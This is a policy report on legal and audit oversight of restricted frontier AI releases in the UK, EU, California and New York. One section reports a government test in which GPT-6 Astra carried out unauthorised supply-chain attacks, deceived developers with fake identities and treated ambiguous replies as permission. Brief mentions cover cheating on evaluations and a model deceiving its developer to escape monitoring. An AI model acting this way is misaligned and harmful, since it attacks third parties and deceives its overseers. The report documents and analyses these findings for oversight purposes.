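One reason is that these organisations employ machine learning experts, who understandably would rather study models that deceive people than do the duller work of checking a list of contractors against a list of active passwords. An ordinary auditor could do that check without knowing how a language model works, but nobody has publicly invited one to do it.

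## Government testing and legally required audits

A government doesn't need a developer's invitation if the law lets it demand information or access. But under most of the new AI laws, important duties begin when a developer releases a model, and a developer that has given a model to 50 selected companies might argue that it hasn't released the model yet.

### Whether giving a model to partners counts as releasing it

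California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" as to "make a frontier model available to a third party for use" or for modification, copying or combination with other software. A release to even one partner, such as a bank that uses Mythos to scan its own code, is therefore a deployment. The developer must publish its transparency report no later than the day that release starts.

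Access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment, so Anthropic doesn't deploy a model by letting METR test it for a week. The definition doesn't mention money, so a partner with free credits is still a user, and paying an evaluator doesn't turn its testing into deployment.

Access with a mixed purpose is harder to classify. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and published its system card on 7 April, many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If they were mainly trying it out for Anthropic, the company hadn't yet deployed it. If they were mainly fixing bugs in their own software, the transparency report was arguably due weeks earlier. They were probably doing both, and the law has no test for which purpose is primary.

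The EU AI Act defines "placing on the market" as the "first making available" of a model on the EU market. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. There is no minimum number of customers. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 give API access as an example, and most partners reach restricted models that way. Giving a first commercial partner in Europe access to a restricted model should therefore count as placing it on the market.

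The act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it probably doesn't cover free access for an independent evaluator to test a model. A free trial for a prospective customer is probably covered, because the developer is trying to make a sale. The table applies both definitions to five cases. These conclusions are interpretations of the text, and a court or regulator could disagree.

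| Who gets the model | Deployed under SB 53? | Placed on the EU market? |
|---|---|---|
| A paying partner in Germany | Yes | Yes |
| An American partner with free credits and no European users | Yes | Probably not |
| A French company on a free trial | Yes, unless the trial is mainly an evaluation | Probably |
| An independent evaluator, before release | No | Probably not |
| A contractor whose workers rate the model's answers | No | Probably not |

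The last row matters for vendor environments. The 50,000 people who used Claude without biological filters were helping to develop it, so their access wasn't a deployment under SB 53.

### The UK institute's test of Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) probably publishes more about restricted models than any other public body. Its April test of Mythos Preview gave the public one of the few checks on Anthropic's claims that didn't come from the company or a partner.

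AISI used two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. In a cyber range, it has to carry out many steps of an attack in the right order on a simulated network. AISI found continued improvement on the capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on the cyber ranges.

The range, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step break-in at a company. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second with two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts each are far too few to show which model is better, but they do show that both could sometimes complete the attack when nobody was defending the network and there was no penalty for setting off alerts.

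### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

In the first of two different tests, the institute checked whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets it had no permission to attack. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people download, as Mythos 5 did during the tests at Irregular. To avoid another real incident, the institute used a tool called Petri, in which language models simulate the whole outside world. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

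Astra completed an attack of this kind in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the institute then rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. It often asked for permission first, got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as a yes.

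The main doubt about these numbers is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. After reading the transcripts, the institute thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The institute tested the model before OpenAI released it to the public but published the results afterwards, on 28 September.

The second test measured ability on Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive research, with three separate groups of Windows computers for office work, administration and research. A security firm, SpecterOps, helped build it, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. The model starts on a machine with network access but no login, and has to recover the hashed password of the research group's administrator. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) stresses that the models received only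 this objective.

According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Twelve out of twelve is a striking result, but it doesn't establish that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would manage twelve in a row about one time in twenty. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck. The conditions are a bigger reason for caution, and the institute listed them at length:

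- It disabled the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to respond.
- One standard Windows defence was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from the start, which the designers hadn't intended.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

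Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he called it a significant step up.

Outsiders can't use the Zero Energy test to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's restricted ones, because AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists only three models in that test, all from OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* takes the results to mean that the Astra models are far better than Mythos Preview at finding ways to attack. That may well be true, but the comparison uses results from two different cyber ranges.

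### What these tests add to the scrutiny of a restricted release

The institute disabled Astra's safeguards, so its results are closer to what an approved partner can do with the model than to what an ordinary customer can do. Daybreak Red relaxes some of the same safeguards for partners, though OpenAI still monitors them and can block their requests. If a model sometimes attacks third parties when its filters are off, a partner working with weaker filters needs a good sandbox and monitoring. The institute concluded that sandboxing and monitoring may be necessary, and warned that both could become less reliable as models improve.

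AISI's scores can overstate or understate a model's abilities. In July the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can inflate scores. Limits on computing power can lower scores, and the institute has shown that raising those limits changes which tasks a model can solve.

Some of its work covers more than the models themselves. It has attacked frontier developers' internal monitors and reported early lessons. In October it tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biology tools from limited information. This matters for restricted releases because restricting a tool achieves little if anyone with a public model can copy it. None of these projects examined a developer's list of partners.

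Government testers also make mistakes. In its own July incident, the institute had told the agents which simulated networks to attack and named several systems as off limits. OpenAI explains that the institute gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and that it had also disabled the cyber classifiers. The institute itself disclosed the incident, later examined why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, and ran Zero Energy without internet access.

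### What the American institute publishes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that its new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and that its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

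In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and wrote publicly about both. In July 2026 they jointly published an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found weaker at cyber tasks than the leading closed American models. A published government evaluation would be much more useful for Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber, because outsiders can't download and test those models themselves, as they can with Kimi K3.

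CAISI may have tested those models too, but CBS News noted that the confidential White House framework doesn't require anyone to publish results or confirm that a test took place. Yet confirming that officials tested a named model on certain dates would reveal very little sensitive information.

### When a developer declines

The British institute can't require anyone to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release but say it depends on developers' goodwill.

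In September that goodwill conflicted with Washington's request to review new models first. Anthropic didn't give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, and said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint. This is an odd reason to turn away a tester, because evaluators get a model to find out what is wrong with it, not to use it as partners do. At least in California, giving an evaluator access doesn't count as deployment. Anthropic could have kept its partner list entirely American and still let the institute test the model.

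The institute could do nothing about being refused access to Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He wrote that its relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". Without access to Mythos 5.1, the institute could not rule out that it was one of those models. The institute tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, so the refusal applied to only one version.

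A tester that depends on developers' goodwill might also be reluctant to publish bad news. The Astra results are evidence against this, because they were published even though they showed a developer's new model running unauthorised attacks in more than a quarter of its runs. The worry is still reasonable for results the public never sees.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the problem in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when official and company assessments differ. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to access models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a bill in the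 next session and a separate regulator that could require independent verification of safety claims, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service.

The government hasn't gone that far. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* still describes him as asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help. Even a strong British law would have limits, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. It could control what they sell in Britain but would be much harder to enforce against a model that only American partners can use.

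### The EU's powers

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The AI Act lets the Commission act in roughly this order:

1. It can request documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or to the source code.
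3. It can require the developer to comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or supplies misleading information. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers cover any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Stricter duties, such as testing for serious risks and protecting the model against theft, apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

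The EU is therefore the clearest example of a regulator that could examine a restricted model against the developer's wishes. There appears to be no public record so far of the AI Office using these powers to force an evaluation or fine a developer. The office may have requested information without announcing it, and its powers, which are four months old, may influence developers before it uses them.

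If a developer releases a model only to customers outside Europe, it probably hasn't placed the model on the EU market, so the AI Office has little basis for demanding access. OpenAI's first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it limited to the United States, may be an example. The partners' European customers would still have been affected by whatever the model did to the software they use.

The act also has no rule about which organisations a developer should choose. The AI Office could ask for the selection criteria as part of the developer's plan for preventing misuse, and could object if careless vetting created a serious risk. But it would have little reason to step in if a developer unfairly turned down a hospital, because the refusal would create no such risk.

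### What California and New York require

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they handle ten subjects. With each new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

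One of the ten subjects is the use of third parties to assess risks. The law requires a developer to describe its approach but not to hire anyone, so a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider was involved. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also a poor fit for restricted models. It covers an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. For hacking, it counts only attacks that the model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because human attackers could use it. If a criminal with a stolen login directed the model step by step, the harm would generally fall outside the definition, however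 large. A developer's required summary could therefore leave out much of the danger that led the developer to restrict the model.

The transparency report must list the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on them. That would presumably include Anthropic's rule that its first Mythos partners use the model for cybersecurity, but not the partners' names or the special terms of a single contract. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased model weights, but in the April incident contractors misused an API key and nobody took the weights.

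According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal body. This exception could matter for releases the government helps to arrange. If a contract kept part of a release secret, the developer could argue that the contract overrode the duty to publish. Outsiders don't know whether any such contract exists.

Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in that much about every 13 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be about $1.2 billion. California's fine alone won't make a large developer delay a release, though a lawsuit would still be embarrassing and fines for several violations would add up.

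New York's RAISE Act will impose much the same duties from 2027. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an office for frontier developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may be the more important difference, because a permanent supervisor can build up knowledge of a company that a prosecutor arriving after a disaster would lack.

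| Law | Who is covered | What the developer must show | To whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Documentation, and access to the model on request | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | A safety framework and a report on each new model, plus summaries about internal use | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
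| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | The public and state officials | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Independent audits in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further than both states with SB 315, which provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. By then, a developer that began restricted releases to a closed list of partners in April 2026 will have been running them for more than a year and a half.

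The value of such an audit depends on the standard the auditor uses. An auditor who uses the developer's own safety framework can find that the company broke its commitments, but not that those commitments were too weak. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview didn't stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so an auditor who checked the company only against that policy could reasonably not examine how it chose its partners.

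In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to set their own criteria instead of only confirming the company's. They also want audits to cover the whole organisation, including information security and how it makes safety decisions, because the test results for one model can look harmless while a dangerous practice elsewhere goes unnoticed. Such audits would cover vendor environments. They could also cover partner selection, since intentional misuse is one of the four kinds of risk the paper lists.

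To keep auditors independent, the proposal would have them disclose financial ties to the company and observe a waiting period before moving between audit work and industry. Standard contract terms would stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get a redacted one. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. Without that last rule, a yearly audit could be out of date within weeks, given that Anthropic released three versions of Mythos 5 between June and November.

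Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels as a baseline for most frontier developers, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the upper two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so even a well-designed law could not yet provide certainty that a developer hadn't deceived its auditor.

SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over harm. The main penalty would be losing that protection. Certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, so the state would have to be willing to withdraw its approval from lax ones.

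AB 1405 proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them. Readers could then look up who had signed an audit. But a registry doesn't require any developer to hire the auditors on it, and enrolment doesn't show that they are competent. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation and a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

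### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Its commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year.

The reported commitment provides for outside review but leaves open most of the terms that determine how useful a review is, including who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see, which standard applies and whether the public can read the results. If OpenAI's November agreements with its four embedded assessors satisfy the auditor clause, a company could comply through several narrow research projects, none of which examines its partners or vendors. Those projects would fall well short of the audits that Brundage and colleagues describe.

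The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty, but a company that misleadingly claims to have followed it could still violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements. If a company announced that an external auditor had examined its models when the auditor had only read a summary, California's attorney general might have a case.

The table shows how fully each arrangement covers the three parts of a restricted release that are hardest for outsiders to check. "Gap" means that the known terms don't require anyone to examine that part.

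| Arrangement | Partner selection | Vendor environments | Redacted findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's tests | Gap | Gap | Partly: it makes and publishes findings of its own, but has no right to the developer's |
| US government tests | Gap: officials help choose some partners, but nobody has to review the choice | Gap | Gap for the public: officials needn't publish anything |
| EU AI Act | Partly: the AI Office can ask about vetting that affects serious risks, but not about fairness | Partly: through the duty to protect riskier models | Covered for the regulator, gap for the public |
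| SB 53 | Gap: only general conditions of use | Gap, except for the security of unreleased weights | Partly: the developer must describe each redaction and keep the full text |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Gap | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, with a permanent state office |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Depends on the scope of the audit | Depends on the scope of the audit | Depends on what the auditor can see and publish |
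| SB 813 and AB 1405, as proposed | Gap, unless a certifier chose to include it | Gap, unless a certifier chose to include it | Gap |
| White House Accord | Gap | Gap | Gap: no reported right to the full text |

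## How outsiders can appeal, complain or report a concern

Outsiders can't start government tests or audits, which begin when an official asks for them or a law requires them. Someone who has been turned away by a developer, or who thinks a developer has broken a promise, needs to find a person or body that accepts complaints and can act on them. The routes are very different for a rejected researcher, an open-source maintainer, a contractor's employee and a member of the public.

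### A researcher whom the developer turns down

If an independent security researcher applies to OpenAI for Daybreak and fails the identity check, OpenAI sometimes allows another attempt. The researcher can also write to support staff, but OpenAI says they can't override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks. The company sets no deadline for a reply. It also says Daybreak isn't available in every region but doesn't list the regions, so a refusal may be due to where the applicant lives.

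Users who already have access can complain more effectively. If OpenAI's filters block clearly defensive work, an approved user can send support the exact error message, the time and the request's ID. A user who loses access because of weak account security is told which requirement they no longer meet, and can fix the problem and apply again. OpenAI explains these technical failures more fully than its judgements about trust. It has some reason to withhold details of those judgements, because a fraudster who learns which check failed can prepare better for the next attempt. That risk does not justify denying honest applicants a second review by a different member of staff.

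Anthropic has a form for appealing account suspensions. It isn't clear whether the form helps applicants rejected by the Cyber Verification Program, since they had no special access to lose. They may have to apply again with better evidence, which is practical because Anthropic publishes much of what it wants to see.

European privacy law may offer individuals more than either company does. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people in the EU can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. If a computer alone made a decision that significantly affects someone, they can usually demand a human review and an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's highest court upheld the right to an explanation for an Austrian customer after a phone company used an automated credit check to refuse her a €10-a-month contract. A researcher who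 needs Daybreak for work could argue that a refusal matters at least as much, though this is untested. National data protection authorities take complaints and can order a company to comply or fine it. Only individuals have these rights, so a firm that fails to get Red Team Access can't use them.

A rejected applicant could also turn to competition law, but US courts generally let a company choose its customers. The Supreme Court reaffirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) and left only narrow exceptions for monopolists. In the EU, a dominant company may have to supply something that its competitors can't do without. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer restricted models for security work, so it would be hard to show that any one of them is dominant.

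A small security company denied access would have a stronger antitrust case if a larger rival that was already a partner had persuaded the developer to exclude it. US law treats such an agreement much more severely than a decision one company makes alone, and a successful plaintiff recovers three times its losses. But the companies that made the agreement would hold the emails needed to prove it, and the plaintiff would need some evidence of its own before a judge let it demand them.

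A complaint to the European Commission is cheaper than a lawsuit. The Commission aims to tell complainants within about four months whether it will investigate further. Someone with a legitimate interest can insist on a formal decision and challenge a rejection in court. If the Commission finds an abuse, it can fine the company up to 10% of its turnover and order it to end the abuse.

### When a government had a say in the refusal

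If US officials influenced the decision, the researcher can request those officials' records under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies such as the Commerce Department and the NSA normally have 20 working days to answer, though they often take much longer. They can withhold classified material, companies' confidential business information and internal advice. The act doesn't cover the president's closest advisers.

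A researcher whose records request yields nothing can appeal within the agency and then sue, as Protect Democracy did over the White House's confidential framework. A narrower request, such as one for any record that mentions the researcher's own application, might work better. Even a heavily redacted page would show that officials had seen the application. But the NSA might refuse to confirm or deny that it had such a record.

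Judicial review would let the researcher challenge the decision itself. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a person harmed by an agency's final decision can ask a federal court to set it aside as arbitrary. A judge who agreed would normally send the matter back to the agency rather than order it to admit the researcher.

The main obstacle is that developers' participation is formally voluntary. The government would argue that it only gave advice and that the developer, a private company not covered by the act, made the decision. The judge might also doubt that a ruling against the agency would help, since the developer could still refuse. The researcher's best evidence would be public statements like OpenAI's in June that it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request.

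Courts sometimes examine whether a voluntary arrangement was really voluntary. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing somebody's speech for them. A researcher could rely on that case if officials had blocked them for criticising the administration, but probably not if officials had blocked them without stating a reason.

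Executive Order 14409 adds to the difficulty. It creates no enforceable rights and contains no criteria for trusted partners that a judge could apply. An export-control directive like the one in June is even harder to challenge, because Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on court review. A constitutional claim would still be possible, but Anthropic could bring one more easily than a researcher who had lost access to its model.

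### A maintainer whose code a partner has scanned

A partner doesn't need an open-source maintainer's permission to scan a project. Open-source licences let anyone download the code, and OpenAI allows Daybreak customers to test systems they own or operate, which presumably includes a copy on their own computers. The maintainer will normally learn of the scan only if the partner reports a flaw.

No general US law requires the partner to report what it finds. Security researchers instead follow a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Anthropic had published hashes of flaws it found, and in April it promised to reveal those flaws within 135 days of reporting them to the software's maintainers. OpenAI adopted a policy in June 2025 for flaws it finds in other people's software, but chose not to set a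 fixed deadline. These policies cover the developers' own findings, so a bank that uses Mythos to find a flaw follows the bank's policy, if it has one.

This means a partner could fix the flaw in its own copy, tell no one, and leave everyone else exposed without breaking a rule. Most large partners have good reason to report the flaw, since they will want the fix in the next official version and won't want to maintain a separate one forever. But if a partner stayed silent, the maintainer would have no way to find out, because the developer's records of the scan are confidential and may no longer exist after 30 days.

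The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will partly close this gap in December 2027. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product will have to report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. The duty covers products sold in the EU, so it would apply to a phone maker but not to a bank that only uses the component internally.

A maintainer may also have the opposite problem of too many reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after receiving many poor ones written with AI. A better model should produce fewer false alarms, but a project with two volunteers still couldn't fix 200 real flaws in 90 days.

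If a partner threatens to publish too soon, the maintainer can ask the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to mediate. The center normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not there is a fix, but can agree to a different date. If somebody registers a false flaw in the CVE catalogue, the maintainer can ask for the entry to be marked as disputed. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse also checks and ranks reports. All three depend mostly on cooperation, and none can force a partner to hand over a finding it wants to withhold.

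### A contractor's employee who sees a breach

Suppose an employee at a data-labelling company notices colleagues using a restricted model through a stolen key, much as a few contractors did in April. The employee could tell a manager, who might be embarrassed or involved, or contact the developer's security team directly. The developer can cut off the key within minutes. But the employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement with the labelling company and may fear losing the job.

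California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers from retaliation by AI developers only if they are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Early drafts also covered contractors and board members. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* shows that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed them, although an expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting contractors and third parties. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the article.

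Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said developers wanted to protect their trade secrets, and that the more people the law covered, the more might abuse its protection. This argument is weaker for confidential reports to a state official than for leaks to the press, which SB 53 doesn't protect.

The article also argues that the law protects employees only after somebody has been hurt, or if they can predict a catastrophe. The text that the California Legislature passed is somewhat broader, because it also protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, for example by ignoring its own safety framework, even if nobody has been hurt. But a stolen key that nobody has used to cause harm would often be neither a catastrophic danger nor a violation of the act.

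People covered by SB 53 can report concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on what it has done in response. If they sue over a punishment and show that their report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

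The labelling company's employee has to rely on other laws. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in force, and that law protects employees in any industry who report a suspected legal violation to the government. Using a stolen key is probably a crime, so an employee in California who reported it would likely be protected from retaliation by the labelling company. It is less clear whether the law would protect that person if the developer just asked the company to take them off the project. New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which since 2022 has also covered individuals who work as independent contractors.

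EU rules give contractors more protection. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from people with a professional connection to the provider of a general-purpose model. They can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they should hear about follow-up measures within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It expressly covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers.

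However, the directive works through the national laws and courts of EU countries, and many people who rate AI answers live elsewhere. A worker in Kenya could send the AI Office an anonymous report but would have little protection if the employer found out who sent it.

Talking to a journalist may get a faster result. Anthropic closed the contractors' route on the day it received an outside tip, which may have come from Bloomberg. But someone who goes public has the EU directive's protection only under certain conditions, such as when official channels have failed or the public is in imminent danger.

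### A member of the public or a rival company

Someone with no connection to the developer has more places to complain, but almost none of them has to answer.

| Who receives the complaint | Who can complain | Must they answer? | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Anyone, about a "critical safety incident" | No, and they don't have to review the complaint | Pass it to other officials |
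| California attorney general | Anyone | No | Investigate, issue subpoenas and sue |
| Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | No, the agency doesn't resolve individual complaints | Investigate, sue or negotiate a binding settlement |
| EU AI Office, public complaints tool | Any person or organisation, but not about the main duties of model providers | No fixed deadline | Investigate AI systems that it supervises |
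| EU AI Office, downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | No fixed deadline | Demand information, evaluate the model, order changes and seek fines through the Commission |
| EU scientific panel | No formal right, though anyone can write to its members | No | Send the AI Office a formal alert |
| Member of Congress | Anyone | No | Question the developer publicly. A subpoena requires a committee |

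The California office is the one most obviously designed for concerns about frontier models. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where members of the public can report incidents confidentially. They must give the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, and say whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, which an outsider often won't know.

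Few incidents qualify. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring or control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk

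A developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. None of the first three would cover the use of a stolen API key that caused no physical injury or catastrophic harm.

Even the Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting rules in California's AI law, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation that could break through a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That would have covered OpenAI's own attack on Hugging Face, but the legislative session was in its last days, and it wasn't clear that lawmakers could make the change in time.

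Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, promise to give the AI Office a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, within five days. This should catch more incidents of this kind, though the public doesn't see these reports either.

Somebody who reports an incident to California may never learn what happened to the report. The state's public records law doesn't cover these reports. The office must review reports from developers, but only "may" review reports from the public. From January 2027, it will publish a yearly summary with the names removed. If the summary counts public and developer reports separately, it will at least show whether the public uses the portal and how many of the public's reports the office reads.

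Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it doesn't accept complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the main duties of general-purpose model providers. A citizen who believes that Anthropic assessed the risks of Mythos carelessly therefore can't use it. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says complainants must also give their names.

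Complaints about those duties go through a channel that the European Commission opened at the end of July and describes in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Only downstream providers, meaning companies whose own AI systems contain a general-purpose model, can use it. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that a company must email a signed form, show that it qualifies and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach.

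A restricted model has few downstream providers or none. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to embed its restricted access in products for others, so hardly anyone outside the company could become a downstream provider of GPT-6 Cyber. The security suppliers that are building Mythos into their products may qualify, but they need Anthropic's approval to continue. A company that builds on an ordinary Claude model is a downstream provider of that model and could try to complain about Mythos, but it is unclear whether the Commission would accept the complaint.

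An outsider with good evidence could instead try to persuade the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts who should understand a technical argument. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The AI Office may then use its powers to investigate but doesn't have to.

### The Midas Project's allegation about SB 53

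In February 2026, barely a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute, which concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model on general release. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework, and the Midas Project argued that, at this rating, the framework required special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The group said OpenAI had released the model without them.

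OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model lacked that ability. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

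OpenAI rated the model "High" and released it without the extra safeguards because it believed they weren't required. The claim that this broke the law is only an allegation. No ruling has settled it, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The group made its case public, but Nolan doesn't mention a formal complaint.

The allegation is a useful example for outsiders who can't try a restricted model, because it rested mainly on published documents. Anyone can compare a developer's framework with its system card. OpenAI's answer is much harder to test. Other researchers could measure how long a public model works unaided, but if only 50 partners had access, the public would mostly have to take the developer's word.

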